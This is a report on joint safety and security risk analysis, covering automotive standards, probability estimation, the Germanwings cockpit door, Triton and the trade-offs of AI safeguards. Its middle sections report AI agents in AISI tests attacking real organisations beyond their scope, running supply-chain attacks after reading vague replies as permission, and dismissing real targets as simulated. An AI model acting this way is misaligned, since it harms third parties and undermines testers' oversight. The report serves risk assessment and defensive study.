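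It is less clear how much the recall changed the industry's rules. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) lists a European project on car security that began in 2009, so work was already under way. ISO and the engineering society SAE began developing ISO/SAE 21434 in 2016 and published it in 2021. Dantas and Nigam say that attacks like this helped motivate the standard. That is plausible, but the Jeep attack was probably one of several reasons.

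### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

Standards such as ISO/SAE 21434 are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition for selling a vehicle in countries that apply it. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the security vendor VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

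A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and separate approval for each type of vehicle. To get that approval, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protections. The approval authority or its technical service then tests a sample of the measures, concentrating on high risks. The manufacturer must also monitor vehicles on the road and report on attacks at least once a year.

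The assessment must consider the threats listed in an annex to the regulation. These include falsified brake settings, an innocent owner or mechanic who is tricked into loading malware, and staff who do not follow security procedures. Manufacturers must therefore consider attacks that depend on human carelessness, which covers two of the three contributions to a mixed pathway. The annex has no entry for the third, a vehicle whose own choices make the attack worse.

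### Friction between the processes

A HARA can stay valid for years if the design does not change, but a TARA may be out of date as soon as someone publishes a new attack. The standards and regulations are also updated at different times. Hänninen and colleagues estimate that safety standards usually take about ten years to revise. The 2025 text of Regulation No. 155 still cites the provisional version of ISO 21448, which the full standard replaced in 2022.

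The vocabulary is also inconsistent. Regulation No. 155 defines a threat as any potential cause of an unwanted incident and includes accidental data leaks in its list, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 is mainly about deliberate attacks. The meaning of the abbreviation TARA varies too. Dantas and Nigam expand it as "Threat Agent Risk Assessment", while Wolschke and colleagues at one point use "Threat Assessment and Remediation Analysis". Two engineers who agree to exchange their TARAs could easily mean different things.

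Sign-off is the most serious difficulty. Hänninen and colleagues warn that a product can pass its safety certification with security weaknesses that could cause an accident, because separate teams and authorities assess the two. Regulation No. 155 helps by making the manufacturer responsible for the whole vehicle. But the manufacturer depends on suppliers, such as the one that made the Jeep's radio. The UK's Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that suppliers cannot obtain approval under the regulation themselves, so manufacturers have to pass the security requirements on to them.

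Coordination has practical advantages over a merger, since each team can keep its own methods and still learn from the other. However, a cross-check compares scenarios that the teams have already written down, so it can miss a combination of them, as the four teams examining the payment agent did. Suppose the emergency brake operates only when the radar and the camera both detect an obstacle. The ISO 21448 team accepts the radar's false alarms because the brake also needs a detection from the camera. The security team finds that an attacker can make the camera report obstacles that aren't there, but rates the impact as minor because the brake also needs a detection from the radar. If the attacker does this as the car approaches a metal sign that sets off a radar false alarm, the car brakes. Both teams have signed off their own analysis without assessing the risk of a collision when the two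 errors coincide.

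## Rating the likelihood of faults, attacks and AI behaviour

Estimating how much risk the two brake teams missed requires knowing how often the radar gives a false alarm near a metal sign and how likely an attacker is to tamper with the camera at that moment. Test drives can supply the first figure but not the second, because the attacker decides when to act. For an AI agent, the estimate also depends on how often the agent itself behaves badly. Most risk tables put all three in a single column headed "likelihood".

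### Three kinds of likelihood

Engineers estimate the rate of a random fault by counting. If a firm's valves stick 12 times in 3 million hours of operation, the estimated rate is 4 per million hours. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 7, but more hours of operation will narrow the range. Counting works because valves of one design keep sticking for the same reasons, whatever the firm does to protect itself.

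An attack's feasibility rating measures only how hard the attack is. The probability of a loss also depends on whether anyone tries and which route they take:

*P(loss) = P(someone attacks) × max(p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, …, p<sub>k</sub>)*

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of success by route *i*, and we take the maximum because a well-informed attacker picks the route most likely to succeed. Suppose a fraudster could get money out of a firm by sending its payment agent a false notice (a 30% chance of success), by telephoning a junior accountant (20%) or by breaking into a supplier's email (5%). If the firm blocks the email route, the fraudster's chance is still 30%. If it instead cuts the false notice's chance to 3%, the fraudster telephones the accountant and has a 20% chance. With accidents, an engineer who removes one cause also removes its share of the losses.

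Real attackers don't know these numbers exactly, and some will just do what they are good at. Others will see the new filter and rob a different firm. The defence affects what attackers do, so a probability that was right before the firm installed the filter may be wrong afterwards.

The feasibility of an attack can also change while the defence stays the same. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test was easier than a real attack because no human defenders were watching and a misconfigured router gave the models a shortcut,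 but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still asked organisations to revisit their risk assessments. An analyst who had rated such an attack as months of work for a team of experts would have good reason to revise that rating.

An AI model's propensity looks more like a fault rate, because testers can run the model many times and count how often it behaves a certain way. But the count depends on the instructions, the tools, the difficulty of the task and the version of the model, so a developer who releases a new version every few months keeps making the old counts obsolete. Testers also can't infer propensity from capability. In one set of cyber tests, AISI found that every model tried to cheat some of the time and that more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less.

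### From one run to ten thousand

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, it behaves well in all *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. So

*P(at least one bad run) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

With *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 10,000, the chance of at least one bad run is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%. A tester who tried the model 1,000 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A company that then gave it 10,000 tasks a day would have at least one bad run on most days.

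But copies of one model are not independent, because they have the same weights and whatever makes one fail is likely to make the rest fail. Suppose the 0.0001 is an average over a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that makes it fail once in 1,000 runs and a 90% chance that it has no flaw. The chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is then about 10%, well below 63%, but if the flaw exists, the company should expect ten failures.

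A more extreme case is a software update that shows every copy the same confusing message at once. If this happens on one day in 10,000 and makes all 10,000 copies fail, the average is still one failure a day. But the company would go about 27 years, on average, without a failure and then have 10,000 in one day. The formula can therefore overstate the chance of any failure while badly understating the chance of many failures at once.

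The same problem affects safeguards. If one copy checks another's work and each misses a certain type of fraud once in 10,000 cases, multiplying the two rates implies that both will miss it once in 100 million. But if the checker misses half of the frauds that the first copy missed, the true figure is one in 20,000.

The shared cause may also lie outside the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, knew of four incidents in which Claude had strayed onto real systems during security tests, and it searched its records for more. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged and found no others as severe. All four incidents came from tests built by one partner, in which the model was told it had no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. The very low rate of four in 9.2 million therefore doesn't measure how often Claude behaves this way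 once someone has made that mistake, which would be more useful to know.

### Harm from harmless requests

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, cause harm even though the user means well and nobody is attacking. They started from ordinary tasks, such as setting up a restricted account for remote login. A language model proposed a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and reworded the request slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models checked that the request still sounded like a real user's and had a safe interpretation. An agent then carried it out, and an automatic judge checked for harm. If the judge found none, the request was revised and run again, for up to ten rounds.

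Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku did something harmful for up to 72.5% of the starting requests that involved the operating system and up to 60.8% of those that involved several applications. The requests came from tasks on which the model had done no harm in five runs with the original wording. In the remote login example, an agent turned on password login for the whole machine, which made every account easier to break into.

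The search continued until it found harm or ran out of rounds, so the 72.5% is not the share of runs that go wrong. Ten independent attempts, each with a 12% chance of finding harm, would give about the same result. Jones and colleagues' attempts were not independent, since each revision drew on the results of the last. Five harmless runs with the original wording are also weak evidence that a task is safe, because an agent that did harm 20% of the time would still produce five harmless runs about one time in three.

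The automatic judge overreported harm. Three researchers reviewed a sample of its findings and upheld 79.5%. For one set of severe cases with the stronger model, Claude 4.5 Opus, human review lowered the success rate from 93.3% to 56.7%.

Jones and colleagues also took 117 requests that reviewers had confirmed as harmful and ran each three times on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the requests caused harm at least once. A firm that uses one company's model to check another's should therefore not assume that the two models' mistakes will be independent.

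All these figures overestimate how often ordinary users will come to harm, because testers searched for wording that would cause it. The figures are a better measure of how easily harm can be found. To estimate frequency, testers would need a random sample of what people really ask. They would also need a separate test for planted instructions, which Jones and colleagues deliberately excluded.

### What the AI Security Institute measured

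AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI gives the number of runs for two of the seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 10 runs involved its model, Claude Mythos 5.

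| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The overall rate of 8% doesn't match the rate observed for any of these models. Mythos 5's observed rate was 21%, but if the runs were independent, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The zeros for the other five models are weaker evidence than they look, because those models averaged only nine runs each. A model that misbehaved 20% of the time would have about a 13% chance of showing no misbehaviour in nine runs.

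The runs were not independent, either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

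AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later test, which language models simulated entirely so that nothing real was at risk. AISI again switched off the filters. It looked for supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) against targets outside the test's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

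Some of the difference may depend on how the simulation answered Astra's questions. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. The figure might have been much lower if an operator had replied "no".

OpenAI ranked the two models in the opposite order. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but it and AISI's could both be right, because Astra could behave better than Sol in everyday programming and worse when it is stuck on a hard security challenge. Neither test is much help to a firm that wants to predict how an agent would behave when paying its bills.

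Even for one model, the attack rate depends on where the runs start. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July incident from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The 83% is compatible with the 21% because the replays all started from a situation that many ordinary runs may never reach. If a model reached such a situation in a quarter of its runs, attacked in 83% of those and never attacked otherwise, it would attack in about 21% of all runs. The 83% is more relevant if an attacker can create the situation at will.

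### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better under observation, it will look safer than it is. But if it believes its targets are imaginary, it may do things it would not do to real people and so look more dangerous than it is.

Both effects follow from the same formula. If the model recognises a fraction *a* of its runs as tests, its measured rate of bad behaviour is

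*q = a × q<sub>aware</sub> + (1 − a) × q<sub>unaware</sub>*

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 10% of the time when it does not, testers will measure a rate of 2.8%, while users will experience about 9.6%. If those two rates are swapped, testers will measure 8.2% and users will experience about 1.5%. More test runs will not close the gap, because they only make the measurement of *q*, the rate of misbehaviour in tests, more precise.

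Testers could try to sort the runs by whether the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but a tester who discards every run that mentions one will lose some of the most important evidence. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. So "this is only a test" may be an excuse for an attack as well as a cause of one. They recommend treating bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

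Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they are more aware of being evaluated. The difference matters to a buyer because only improved training would make the agent safer in use.

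### Rating the payment agent

An analyst still has to decide what to do with numbers like these. The hypothetical payment agent is a useful test case because the loss depended on a manager's loose instruction, a fraudster's notice and the agent falsely confirming that a telephone call had been made.

STPA would leave out the likelihood. The team would record that the agent confirms that a call took place when nobody made one, and that the payment could then go to a fraudster, and would look for a way to prevent it. Nobody could dismiss the scenario as too rare to matter. But a full analysis might produce 200 scenarios, and ranking them by the severity of the loss would not help much if most of them end with money in the wrong account.

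Many firms would use ordinal ratings, which rank events by likelihood without measuring how far apart they are. On a scale from 1 to 5, the manager's loose instruction might get a 4 and the notice a 5, since an email costs almost nothing to send. The false confirmation might get a 2, because it happens in only one payment in 1,000. The ratings give no basis for choosing how to combine them, and the pathway as a whole gets a 2 if the analyst takes the lowest rating, a 3.7 if they take the average and a 5 if they take the highest.

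The rating of 2 is also misleading because it averages over all payments. When a notice makes the box appear, the agent ticks it falsely about half the time.

Adding ratings to an STPA analysis makes this error less likely, because a loss scenario already specifies the context. The analyst has to rate how the agent behaves in that context, and can keep the different kinds of evidence apart:

| Part of the scenario | Evidence | Rating |
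|---|---|---|
| The manager tells the agent to pay everything in the folder | Count from the firm's logs | Most weeks |
| A fraudster's notice is in the folder | Attack feasibility, with the date of the last review | High |
| The agent confirms the call falsely when an account number has changed and a deadline is close | Test runs in that situation | About 1 in 2 |
| The money goes to the fraudster | Severity | Major |

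The team can rank this scenario near the top of the list without merging these rows into one number, because nothing in it is rare. If one part were rare, the team would have to ask whether the attacker could cause it or wait for it, as the intruder did with the stuck valve.

This approach takes more work, since each important context needs its own test runs. It also tempts teams to drop scenarios with low ratings, a temptation that STPA was meant to remove. A sensible compromise is to use the ratings to choose which scenarios to address first, but to require another reason, such as a verified safeguard, before closing one.

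A stepwise probability model goes further and multiplies the chances along the pathway, each one conditional on the steps before it. Suppose a false notice arrives. The manager gives a loose instruction that day with probability 0.4, the agent accepts the notice as genuine with probability 0.25, and it then confirms the call falsely with probability 0.5. The chance that the notice succeeds is

*0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05*

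and if three notices arrive in a year, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%. An analyst who used the agent's average rate of 0.001 in place of the 0.5 would get 0.03%, which is nearly 500 times too low.

The 14% depends on assumptions that the model makes easy to test. If the 0.25 means that one wording in four fools the agent, a fraudster who finds such a wording will keep using it. The chance per notice then rises to 0.2 and the yearly risk to about 49%. If each notice keeps its original chance of success but success attracts other fraudsters, who send 50 notices a year, the yearly risk is about 92%.

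Comparisons between safeguards may be more reliable than the totals. If only a human can tick the box, and the agent persuades a colleague to tick it falsely one time in 20, the risk from three notices falls from 14% to 1.5%. This reduction is a strong argument for the change even if the number of notices is a guess. The argument would be weaker if the fraudster switched to the telephone, a different pathway that needs its own model.

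### The objection to quantifying loss of control

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has applied stepwise models to the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that the approach suits this problem because MITRE ATT&CK, a framework of the techniques attackers use, gives analysts a standard way to divide an attack into steps. Decades of intelligence about real attacks also help them quantify each step.

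Carlucci and colleagues argue that the same approach fails for loss of control. They consider AI agents working inside the company that develops them, and define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm. They say that there is no established way to divide this into steps, that there are no past catastrophes to count, and that propensity tests are too immature to supply the inputs. One of the four authors works at SaferAI, so the criticism does not come only from outsiders.

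The most serious problem seems to be that loss of control may not happen in distinct steps. A company could lose control of an agent gradually, as reviewers approve slightly more of its code each month and read slightly less of it, and there might be no single event to assign a probability to. A model that included only sudden routes would underestimate the probability of losing control by an unknown amount.

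The lack of past cases is a weaker objection in principle, because years without a catastrophe are still evidence about the risk. If five companies had each run such agents for three years without a catastrophe, and the risk were constant and independent, each company's risk would probably be below about 18% a year. But that limit is too high to be useful, and the agents of three years ago were much less capable than today's.

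On propensity tests, the results above mostly support Carlucci and colleagues. If a model attacks in 21% or 83% of runs, depending on where the count starts, an analyst has no obvious number to use. The analyst could enter a range instead, but if the answer then runs from one in a thousand to one in two, it will not settle many decisions.

The payment agent combines the two problems. False-invoice fraud has familiar steps and many past cases, so a firm can reasonably estimate its likelihood. The firm has no comparable list of what the agent might do when the box is locked and the deadline is near. A stepwise model can still cover the routes that analysts know about, provided readers treat the result as a minimum for those routes, not as the risk of the whole pathway.

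## When safety measures and security measures conflict

The payment agent became safer when only a human could confirm bills by telephone, but genuine bills now wait until somebody has time to ring the supplier. Most safeguards have some drawback like this. In the worst cases, a safeguard against accidents helps an attacker, or one against attackers causes an accident.

### Four relations between requirements

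*Disentangling the relations between safety and security* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2009) describes interactions that range from reinforcement to strong antagonism. A year later, Piètre-Cambacédès distinguished four relations, which Torkildson and colleagues summarise.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | Meeting one kind of requirement depends on meeting the other | A car's brakes are safe only if strangers cannot send them commands |
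| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | A mechanical speed limiter protects a centrifuge from both a faulty sensor and a saboteur |
| Antagonism | The requirements or measures pull in opposite directions | A locked door keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | A handrail on a factory's stairs and a password on its payroll system |

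Kolb and colleagues show exactly where the door's requirements clash. Let *f* = 1 mean that there is a fire, *b* = 1 that there is a burglar, and *d* = 1 that the door is open. The requirements are then

*if f = 1, then d = 1*

*if b = 1, then d = 0*

A door that must unlock in a fire and lock against a burglar cannot do both at once, so the design works only if there is never a fire and a burglar at the same time (*f* = 0 or *b* = 0 at all times). Kolb and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. It is even less realistic if the burglar knows how the door works, because setting off the fire alarm may release the lock.

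An emergency bar on the inside of the door removes most of the conflict. It lets people leave without a key but still requires one to enter, so escape and entry no longer both depend on whether the door is locked.

Ordinary fault trees and attack trees cannot represent antagonism, because a locked door contributes to one loss and prevents the other. Kolb and colleagues point out that a NOT gate would fix this. A Bayesian network can also represent it, with two inequalities:

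*P(trapped | locked) > P(trapped | unlocked)*

*P(break-in | unlocked) > P(break-in | locked)*

Someone still has to choose between the accidental risk and the deliberate one. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* uses a simple case to show how ranking both risks in one model can help.

### The cockpit door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. But the cabin crew also need to get in if the pilots lose consciousness. The final report of BEA, the French air accident investigator, on the 2015 Germanwings crash explains how the door on that Airbus A320 dealt with both cases:

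1. Someone outside enters the normal code, which sounds a buzzer, and a pilot unlocks the door.
2. If nobody responds, the person outside can enter an emergency code. The buzzer sounds for 15 seconds, and the door then unlocks for five.
3. During those 15 seconds, a pilot can select LOCK. This keeps the door shut and disables the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot can select it again.

If nobody in the cockpit responds after a crew member enters the emergency code, the system assumes the pilots are incapacitated and unlocks the door. A conscious pilot can select LOCK to keep out a hijacker who has forced a crew member to reveal the code. The design doesn't help if the pilot inside wants to crash the plane, because that pilot can also select LOCK.

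On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until the captain left the cockpit. He then set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and kept the door locked until the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. BEA found that the people who wrote the door rules had expected threats from outside the cockpit and had not fully considered one from inside.

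The investigators considered other designs, including fingerprint access for the crew, a key for a pilot to take when leaving the cockpit, and a door further back so that the toilet was inside the secure area. They concluded that each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. They judged an attack by a passenger to be the greater danger, so they recommended no change to the door.

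BEA did want stricter standards for pilots' mental health. Aviation medicine accepts a 1% risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because a second pilot can take over. BEA argued that the target should be at most 0.01% for disorders that might lead a pilot to endanger the plane deliberately, because a second pilot may be unable to stop that. It acknowledged that this could be hard to achieve.

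Another option is to have a cabin crew member wait in the cockpit whenever a pilot leaves. That person can open the door, and their presence may deter a suicidal pilot. But the rule also lets one more person into the cockpit, which is a security risk. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) recommended the rule in 2015, left the decision to airlines in 2016, and recommended it again in May 2026, according to its bulletin *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026).

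In one incident that EASA cites, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa flight to Seville in February 2024 lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. The Express Tribune's *Lufthansa flight left pilotless for 10 minutes* (2025) reported that the captain used the emergency code after several failed attempts to get back in. AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) adds that Lufthansa had once required a second person in the cockpit but had since changed the procedure.

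EASA now says that the two-person rule has not created safety risks greater than that of a locked-out pilot in the countries and airlines that have it. The rule requires airlines to train people for the task and leaves the cabin with one fewer crew member for a few minutes. EASA's recommendation is not binding, and regulators may accept an alternative that is equally safe.

A joint analysis could have revealed the problem before 2015. An analyst using STPA would treat the pilot as a controller and ask when selecting LOCK could be hazardous. One such case is when the other pilot needs to get in, whatever the reason for selecting LOCK. This is easy to see in hindsight, and finding the hazard would not have produced a better door.

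### Patches and other routine conflicts

Many conflicts between safety and security arise during routine maintenance. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, note that security teams want to install patches as soon as a threat emerges, while safety engineers must revalidate a critical system after any change. If revalidation takes 12 weeks and a new patch comes out every four weeks, the system is always about three patches behind. An attacker who studies the published patches can learn which weaknesses are still open.

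Menon and Vidalis list several other conflicts:

- A random delay can stop an attacker from working out an encryption key by timing the calculation, but safety engineers need to know the longest time that a brake command could take.
- Security staff may want to disconnect a compromised computer at once, but the rest of the plant may depend on it.
- Security staff may let an attack continue so that they can study it, whereas safety engineers want to stop any harm as soon as possible.

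Menon and Vidalis propose meeting either the safety or the security requirement and adding a layer of protection for the other. For example, a plant could postpone a patch until engineers have revalidated the system, and meanwhile block network traffic that could exploit the unpatched weakness. A random delay with a fixed maximum might similarly satisfy both requirements. Menon and Vidalis leave a case study for future work, so they do not show how often an extra layer is enough. The extra layer can also fail or create another conflict.

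AI developers face a version of the patching problem. Retraining a model to resist a newly discovered trick may also change how it behaves in other situations, so developers have to choose between leaving the trick usable and releasing a model they have only partly retested.

### Triton

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the plant down in an emergency. That role makes it an obvious target for attackers. *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* (StJohn-Green and Wetherill, 2019) gives the example of a disgruntled employee who has to defeat both the ordinary controls and the safety system to make a storage tank overflow.

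In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The attackers moved from the plant's office network to its industrial network and then to the safety system. There they installed Triton, which was designed to give them complete remote control so they could prevent a shutdown when the plant needed one.

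The malware had bugs, however. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. Investigators looking into the shutdown found the malware. This is a case of mutual reinforcement, because the controllers' checks for internal errors also exposed an intruder. The plant was lucky, since competent attackers might not have triggered the checks.

The controllers also had a physical safeguard. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that they accept new programs only when someone has turned a key to PROGRAM. Dragos, an industrial security company, reported that the key was set to PROGRAM during the attack. Leaving it there would save engineers a trip to the cabinet for each update, but it lets anyone who reaches the controller over the network install a program.

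Connecting a safety system to other networks involves a similar trade-off, because it lets operators see the system's condition more easily but also gives attackers a way in. The FBI recommends isolating the safety network and using a one-way gateway, which lets data out but no commands in. It also recommends an alarm that shows operators when a key is set to PROGRAM. The inconvenience falls mostly on engineers, who can no longer make changes from their desks, and it seems small compared with the benefit of keeping attackers out of the shutdown system.

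The manufacturer fixed the weakness in a version released in June 2018, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that some plants were still using older versions. Revalidation may be one reason for the delay, though the FBI does not say.

Joint analysis could have revealed this problem early, because a plant's safety case usually assumes that the control system and the safety system will not fail together. StJohn-Green and Wetherill recommend asking whether an attacker could cause a condition that the safety analysis dismissed as not credible.

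### Refusals, prompts and stop buttons in AI systems

Similar conflicts arise with measures that protect AI systems. In this table, "documented" means someone has reported the effect, and "argued" means the effect follows from how the measure works.

| Measure | What it is meant to prevent | What it can make worse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing help with cyberattacks | Misuse | Defenders lose the same help | Argued |
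| Asking users for approval | Harmful actions by the agent | Users stop reading the requests | Documented |
| A stop mechanism | An agent continuing to do harm | An attacker can interrupt its work | Argued |
| Detailed logs | Undetected misbehaviour | Private data sits in one more place | Argued |
| Input filters | Planted instructions | An attacker can get genuine messages blocked | Argued |
| Access for outside evaluators | Undiscovered dangerous behaviour | Theft of the model, or harm during tests | Theft argued, harm documented |

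A security engineer checking whether attackers could exploit a flaw in the company's server may ask an AI model the same question an attacker would. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 such requests are malicious, and that the model refuses 90% of the malicious requests and 10% of the legitimate ones. It then refuses 45 malicious requests and 995 legitimate ones, or about 22 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

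One response is tiered access, in which developers give verified users a model that refuses less and keep the stricter one for everyone else. AISI, the British government tester, already gets this kind of treatment, since it ran its cyber tests with the usual filters switched off. Tiered access shifts much of the burden from all defenders to those who cannot easily prove who they are, such as volunteers who maintain free software. It also makes verified accounts worth stealing, and it offers little protection against a verified user who turns hostile, just as the cockpit door gave no protection against the co-pilot.

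A team doing joint analysis would find this conflict only if it counted "defenders cannot fix a flaw in time" as a loss. A developer that lists only losses caused by its own model would probably miss the conflict, because the damage happens on someone else's server.

A better-documented problem with approval prompts is that people get used to frequent notifications and tire of responding to them, according to research cited by Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. They add that many developers already let coding agents act with little oversight, despite risks such as accidental file deletion.

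Asking for approval less often can catch more dangerous actions. Suppose a clerk receives 100 requests a day and reads 5% of them properly, catching 5% of the dangerous actions. If the firm instead sends only the five riskiest requests, which include 90% of the dangerous actions, and the clerk reads 80% of them properly, the clerk catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Doshi and colleagues similarly propose asking only when a decision could lead to an actual loss, and letting fixed rules allow or block the clearer cases. An attacker could still disguise a harmful action as one that needs no approval, or flood the clerk with requests until the clerk stops reading them.

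Users lose time to these prompts and may then get the blame for approving something harmful. An STPA team would probably notice the problem if it treated the user as a controller and asked what information the user needs, but only a trial would show how quickly people stop reading the prompts.

A stop mechanism has to be easy for staff to use without letting an attacker misuse it. Requiring a password makes false stops less likely but may delay a genuine one. Suppose a firm has ten false stops a year, each costing $2,000, for a total of $20,000. It needs a genuine emergency stop once every two years, and a forgotten password would make 4% of those too late, at a cost of $5 million each. If the password prevented every false stop, it would save $20,000 a year, but it would cost

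*0.5 × 0.04 × $5 million = $100,000*

so the firm is better off without it. But an attacker who adds more than 40 false stops a year to the usual ten reverses the result.

The firm could instead make false stops less disruptive. The agent could finish or cancel the payment in progress, and the firm could require a password only to restart the agent. This would work for bills, where a short delay inconveniences customers and suppliers, but not for an agent running a power grid, where stopping may itself be dangerous. A joint analysis should find the problem easily, since analysts using STPA already check when giving a stop command could lead to a hazard.

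### Filters, logs and outside evaluators

Doshi and colleagues warn that an AI model used to check an agent's outgoing emails could block harmless ones by mistake. Filters on incoming messages have the same weakness, and an attacker could exploit it. For example, someone who wanted a supplier to be paid late could send the payment agent messages in the supplier's name, each containing an obvious planted instruction. If the filter responded by blocking the supplier, it would also block the supplier's real messages, which would delay the payment.

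Blocking only the suspicious message instead of all the supplier's messages would limit the damage. Staff would still need to check blocked messages, and a genuine supplier might have to wait. Analysts using STPA could find this problem early if they treated the filter as a controller, because "blocks a genuine bill" is an unsafe control action whether the cause is an error or an attack.

Logs let people see what an agent did. Without them, Anthropic could not have searched millions of transcripts for security incidents. But a full log also contains whatever the agent read, such as a medical appointment in a user's calendar. This creates a risk for the people whose data is in the log. Many of them never agreed to that risk, including people who only sent the user an email.

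To protect privacy, a firm can log which tools an agent used but mask the contents, delete old entries, and require two people to unlock the rest. Masking makes prompt injection harder to investigate, because the planted text may be in the masked contents. Joint analysis is more likely to reveal the log's privacy problem if the team draws a data flow diagram and traces the log to everyone who can open it.

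Outside evaluators need enough access to find behaviour that the developer has missed. Giving them a copy of the model's weights would let them test it thoroughly, but it would give thieves another place to steal the weights from. Evaluators can instead work on the developer's computers and take away only their results, much as a one-way gateway lets data leave a safety system. The public is then somewhat less protected, because the developer can see what the evaluators are testing and could restrict it.

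The evidence of harm during the tests themselves is firmer. In AISI's July 2026 runs, agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations. Evaluators need to switch off some safeguards to learn what a model might do, so they need other safeguards around the test, such as a network with no route to the outside. A joint analysis could reveal this need in advance if its control structure included the test laboratory, which an analysis of the finished product would leave out.

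### Finding conflicts before they cause harm

A team can look for conflicts by tracing each measure to the constraint it serves and then checking its effect on every other constraint. Ten measures and 15 constraints require 150 checks, many of them quick. StJohn-Green and Wetherill mention that IEC 62859, a standard for nuclear power plants, includes examples of potential conflicts. A team could use these as prompts alongside Menon and Vidalis's list.

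For the payment agent, part of the result might look like this:

| Measure | Pay only genuine suppliers | Pay bills on time | Keep private data private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a human can confirm a call | Helps | Harms, because bills wait for staff | No effect |
| A filter blocks suspicious messages | Helps | Harms, because it may block genuine bills | No effect |
| Any employee can stop the agent | Helps | Harms, because some stops will be mistakes | No effect |
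| The firm logs everything the agent reads | Helps | No effect | Harms |

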